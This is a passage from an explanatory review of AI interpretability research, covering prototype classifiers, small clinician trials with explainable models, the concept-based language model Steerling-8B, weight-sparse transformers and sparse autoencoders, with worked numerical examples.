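*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE is unfair to prototype models because it hides the similarity scores they use and relies on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which tend to be unreliable. The first objection is serious, because those scores are part of the explanation. But Kim and colleagues simplified the models because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies. The complete ProtoTree has 511 decision points, and participants had to make only the last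 two decisions themselves. A model whose explanation needs that much trimming is not readable in the way a three-rule list is.

### Trials with clinicians

Tasks involving bird photographs and apartment prices are very different from the high-stakes decisions that Rudin has in mind. Recent trials with clinicians are closer to those decisions, but most are very small.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck model. The model was right about seven of the ten. Participants could correct any concept score with a slider and see the diagnosis update. Seven of the 12 did so, making 93 changes, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Nearly half of the 93 changes were tentative,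 made to see how the model's output would change or because the participant wasn't sure, unlike the error-free corrections that Koh and colleagues simulated.

In a parallel study by Furby and colleagues, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model's advice. Some saw no explanation, some saw concept scores, and others could also adjust the scores. Concept explanations brought people's choices closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Adjusting the scores often raised people's trust in the model, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted.

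In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used a prototype model that estimates a fetus's age from an ultrasound image. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated ages alone, then with the model's predictions, and then with both its predictions and explanations.

| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With predictions | 15.7 days |
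| With predictions and explanations | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The predictions greatly improved the clinicians' estimates of age. The further gain with explanations was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with them. As with the apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's answer. The clinicians were not trained to judge age by eye, so the trial may be weak evidence about tasks they know well.

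This trial also measured appropriate reliance. If a clinician's first estimate was 20 days out and the model's was 9 days out, moving towards the model counted as appropriate, whatever the final estimate. The share of appropriate responses was 65.8% with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, not a significant difference. Confidence rose very slightly and trust did not rise. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the results give no sign of a large one.

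Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Proto-Caps* describes a test in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with a model that explains itself through prototypes and scores for visual attributes. The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the model was right, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. This supports the argument in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) that over-reliance is not unique to post-hoc methods and that critics shouldn't hold those methods to a higher standard. The paper cites studies in which post-hoc explanations improved the performance of clinicians working with AI, and others in which they reduced over-reliance.

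*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* is more encouraging for explainable design. It tested a sparse version of BagNet on images of the retina. Six ophthalmologists looked for signs of diabetic eye disease without the model's help, with its prediction and confidence, and with boxes around the patches that contributed most to the prediction. Three of the six also co-wrote the paper, so an independent trial would carry more weight.

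None of these trials compared clinicians given a readable model with clinicians given a black box and a post-hoc explanation, which is the comparison needed to test Rudin's argument. Such comparisons appear to be very rare. Furby and colleagues came close, but they added saliency maps to a concept model instead of testing the two separately. Some fields lack even simpler tests. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney disease models, found that studies using SHAP, LIME or readable models generally didn't test whether the explanations changed clinicians' decisions.

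### Preference and understanding

Many studies measure which explanations people like. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes one by Gombolay and colleagues in which clinicians who treat neurological disorders saw explanations from both approaches, including decision trees, counterfactuals and feature scores. They rated the trees as the most explainable. This favours readable models, but only on how clear they seemed to the clinicians.

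In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, compared explanations of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They strongly preferred free text written by a language model over LIME, highlighted passages and examples of similar patients. Fluent text is pleasant to read even when it doesn't describe the model's computation, so this preference isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* found that feature scores, counterfactuals and rules all increased clinicians' trust in a model, which is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

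People can also overrate their own understanding. In HIVE, participants rated theirs at 3.8 out of 5 on average after the task, but at 3.5 after learning how they had done. Lage and colleagues found that people preferred explanations they could use quickly, but noted that workers paid per task earn more when they finish sooner. The user studies of the selective concept model and of Clarity call for the same caution because they recorded what people found easier to understand or trust.

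Participants in HIVE said they would give up some accuracy for explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use. These answers were hypothetical, and the participants had just believed most of the wrong predictions they saw.

Nearly all these experiments tested people on single predictions, often within a few minutes. HIVE's studies took 7 to 14 minutes on average. An auditor or developer has days to look for faults in the whole model, and explanations may be more useful for that. In the husky experiment, LIME showed that the classifier relied on snow, and a readable formula can expose faults too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their misleading apartments by reading the model's coefficients and noticing how much an extra bathroom raised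 the predicted price.

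## Can large language models be made explainable by design?

A language model that classifies text can use a concept bottleneck in much the same way as an image classifier. In a 2025 example cited by Madsen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT define the concepts for sorting reviews and news stories. A concept bottleneck is much harder to use for generating text. At each step the model chooses a token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and much of that choice depends on grammar, spelling and phrasing that no short list of concepts covers.

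In 2024, Ismail and colleagues proposed a way around this for generative models. They kept the named concepts, added a channel of unnamed concepts to carry everything else, and used a training penalty to discourage the two sets from pointing in the same directions. The unnamed channel works like the side channels in the bird classifiers and has the same drawback. The company Guide Labs has since used this approach in a model that writes general text.

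### How Steerling-8B adds up a prediction

Guide Labs announced *Steerling-8B* in February 2026. The model has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Madsen and colleagues built it, so all the results for it below come from the developer.

The team first needed a list of concepts broad enough for web pages, mathematics, code and academic writing. They made one in three steps:

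1. **Tag.** Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and have a language model tag each one. This gave about 14 million different tags.
2. **Group.** Sort the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, discard about 17,000 incoherent ones, have a language model name the rest, and merge near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts.
3. **Label.** Train a smaller model to recognise the concepts, and run it on the whole 1.5-trillion-token collection.

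The resulting labels are rough. Another language model rated how well they fitted passages held out from training, and the average was 2.94 on a scale where 3 means "moderately present" and 5 means central to the text.

The labels also apply to whole passages, so they don't say which word expresses a concept. Training deals with this by asking only that the model detect the concept somewhere in the passage. If the model gives a concept probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three positions (invented numbers), the probability that it occurs at least once is

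1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.78

and training compares 0.78 with the passage's label.

In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a list of numbers, h, and the score of each possible token is a weighted sum of those numbers. Steerling-8B splits h into three parts before computing the scores:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept has a learned direction, a list of 4,096 numbers, which the model multiplies by the concept's strength at that position. There are 101,196 unnamed concepts, and the residual is whatever the concepts leave out. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one prediction. Because each token's score is a weighted sum of h, it splits into the same parts:

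score of token y = Σ strength of concept × effect of concept on y + effect of residual on y

Suppose the model has to complete "The judge declared the contract …" and is comparing "void" with "signed". All the numbers here are invented.

| Part | Strength | "void": effect and product | "signed": effect and product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law (named) | 0.9 | 4 → 3.6 | 3 → 2.7 |
| Court rulings (named) | 0.5 | 2 → 1.0 | −1 → −0.5 |
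| An unnamed concept | 0.8 | 2 → 1.6 | 1 → 0.8 |
| Residual | – | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A lead of 2 makes "void" about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as "signed". "Contract law" contributes the most to "void", but it also contributes a lot to "signed", so it accounts for only 0.9 of the lead. "Court rulings" accounts for 1.5. If a user removes that term, the scores become 5.0 and 4.5, and "void" is only about 1.6 times as likely.

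The calculation is exact, but the parts would add up to h even if the concept directions were random, because the model computes the residual by subtracting the concepts from h. Whether the sum explains anything depends on how small the residual is and whether the concepts are named correctly.

Steerling-8B also scores the words in the prompt, using integrated gradients. The model learns by filling in text in which a special marker has replaced some of the tokens, so the marker can serve as the baseline, standing for an absent word. Madsen and colleagues write that the whole path from the marker to the real word consists of states the model was trained on. That seems too strong, because in training each position holds either the marker or a word, never a blend of the two. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to integrated gradients whatever the baseline, so these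 scores don't guarantee a correct prediction of what a small change to the prompt would do.

### What the concepts cost in performance

To measure how much the concept layer harms performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models of several sizes with and without it. They report that the layer shifts the rate at which models improve with computing power by a small amount that stays the same over three orders of magnitude of compute. One reason to expect this is that the list of concepts stays the same length as the model grows. The layer's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B.

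The direct comparison between models with and without concepts covers less than three orders of magnitude in computing power. The planned budgets for the models without concepts run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 17. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², 760 times as much as the largest of them, and has no counterpart without concepts. The team predicted its error fairly well from the smaller concept models (2.61, against an actual 2.72). This shows that concept models improve predictably, but not how good an ordinary model would have been with the same data and computing power.

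The other evidence on whether building in explainability lowers performance is a comparison with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores on two sets of benchmarks, one for the basic models and one for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Basic | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
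| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The basic version of Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average of the models it was compared with, as the developer says. The instruction-following version, which is closer to what most people use, is about 26% below the average. The models also differ in data, training methods and compute, so these comparisons can't show how much of the gap the concepts cause. The other models all date from 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

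### How much do the names explain?

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction passes through concepts by comparing the sizes of the three parts:

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

For "void" in the invented example, this share is (4.6 + 1.6) / 6.4, or 97%. The named concepts alone make up 72%. Steerling-8B's average share is 88%, and 89% after instruction training, but those figures include the unnamed concepts too, so a reader can't tell from them how much of a typical prediction has an explanation in words.

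Some unnamed concepts can be named later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* compares these with concepts that had names from the start. On a measure of coherence, the concepts named from the start mostly score around 0.35 to 0.45 and those named later around 0.20 to 0.30, though the two groups' scores overlap a lot. The later names are post-hoc explanations and may be wrong.

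The residual is small, but the team kept it because it improved accuracy in a smaller model. When trained without a residual, that model levelled off at about 31% accuracy in choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, compared with 36% when trained with one.

A human study also tested the concept names. Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, but did not see the label. In 55% of responses across 100 concepts, they said the words formed a recognisable idea, and in 17% they said the words were incoherent or noisy. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

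The study shows that the names usually suit the labelled text. To test what the trained model does with the concepts, the team separately had a language model judge whether the words each concept promotes match its name. The average score was 3.8 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 means a match with minor noise.

Leakage could still occur. Madsen and colleagues themselves give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

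Their main precaution is to replace the model's own concept strengths with the labelled ones for part of its training. In small models, phasing out the labels early reduced the match between concepts and words from about 3.7 to 2.6. For Steerling-8B, they phased out the labels late, so that the model would learn to work without them, as it must in use. The match didn't get worse, but that score only measures which words a concept promotes. Leakage would be visible in when and how strongly a concept is active, which none of the team's four interpretability measures tests directly. One of them tracks overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and it rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training. A more direct test would replace the predicted strengths with true labels and check whether the output improved, as researchers have done with birds and X-rays.

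A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect. The design rules out the simplest version of this problem, because removing a concept's term always changes the score by that term. That guarantee doesn't cover the model's earlier layers. After the main training run, the team tried to steer the text by adding a concept's direction to those layers, but about a third of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the team applied it. Extra training on such interventions improved steering. It then scored 1.15 out of 2 on a test that combines how clearly the concept appears with how well the text reads, about the same as naming the concept in a prompt had scored before the extra training (1.16).

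The developers describe inherent interpretability as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and don't claim to have made the whole model readable. The sum shows how the concepts produced a score, but 32 layers of ordinary network computed the strength of each concept, and those layers are as opaque as the concept detectors in the image models.

### Making the network itself sparse

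Another approach tries to make those inner steps readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit can therefore take input from only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

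Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the connections between them) that could do each one. They removed a unit by freezing it at its average value, so that it no longer responded to the input. At the same level of performance, circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary ones.

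One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and has 12 units and 9 connections:

1. At the opening quotation mark, one unit becomes positive for either kind of mark. It works as a quote detector.
2. Another unit becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head, which copies information between positions, uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second unit.
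4. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved the model's performance on the task, and removing only the circuit severely reduced it. These results are much stronger evidence than a saliency map gives, although Gao and colleagues note that freezing units at their average is an imperfect test.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, and understanding it let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. The model averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text instead of counting the open brackets. Suppose it writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15 (an invented threshold). A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the same list is 20 tokens long, the average falls to 0.1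 and the model writes only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

These tasks are very simple, and the researchers fully examined only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day's work. The bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the quotation circuit, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. In harder tasks, a concept is often still spread over several units that also have other functions.

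The larger obstacle is that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the strongest ones, and they had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models each have a meaning that a person can state, far more than in ordinary models. This is encouraging because someone could then study a weight without first choosing a task. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

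### Sparse autoencoders for models that already exist

Explaining an ordinary language model requires a post-hoc method, and sparse autoencoders have been among the most popular. The theory behind them is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. The autoencoder is meant to recover those directions.

Researchers first tried this on small language models and found features for DNA sequences and legal terms. Later work extended it to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Features in Claude included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and behaviour relevant to safety.

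An autoencoder can reconstruct activations sparsely and accurately without finding the network's own features. Suppose a network has one direction for "judge", (1, 0), and another for "court", (0, 1), and that most texts with one also have the other. A text with both has the activation (1, 1). An autoencoder needs two active features to reconstruct this from the true directions, but only one if it has learned a single merged direction, (0.71, 0.71). The merged feature therefore incurs a lower sparsity penalty, even though the network represents the two concepts separately.

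*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how many features autoencoders could recover from artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. The features became active independently, so the problem in the judge example didn't arise. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and another kind recovered 3 of the 3,200.

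Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared trained autoencoders with handicapped ones. One version kept its feature directions at random values, and another could move them only slightly from a random start. A third fixed at random the weights that decide which texts activate each feature. If the usual tests measure real understanding, the trained autoencoders should win easily. These are the headline results:

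| Test | Trained | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Features a language model can describe | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single features that match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses, but the features could still be meaningful. Each handicapped version could still learn something, and the one with slightly movable directions could learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues let each direction turn until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8, or about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can then reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. By comparison, a random direction in the main model they studied, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically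 has a similarity of about 0.02 with a given feature. Defenders of the method can also cite the good result for TopK to blame particular designs instead of the whole approach, though TopK still found only 43% of the features.

Instability is another problem. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points find different features. Equally accurate rule lists can also differ, but each correctly explains its own predictions, whereas two autoencoders' sets of features, or dictionaries, are competing explanations of the same computation. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary can't conclude that the model has no such concept, because another dictionary might contain one.

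Kulkarni and colleagues combined the two approaches by removing the features that were hardest to interpret or use for steering and adding a layer for concepts the user chooses. On average, this improved their interpretability score by 32% and their steering score by 15%. They tested the method on systems that describe or generate images, so the gains may not carry over to models that work only with text.

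The most capable language models remain opaque. Madsen and colleagues describe the normal practice in 2026 as training the strongest model possible and then trying to reverse-engineer it. Anthropic researchers have traced circuits in production models by using sparse features in place of parts of the network. Gao and colleagues consider this progress, but note that the method doesn't fully explain attention. An earlier method produced circuits with thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections, too many for a person to follow, unlike the nine-connection circuit for closing a string.

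Gao and colleagues suggest using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two side by side, with a translator between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They propose training such a sparse partner for a frontier model on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, since explaining everything the model does would take too much compute.
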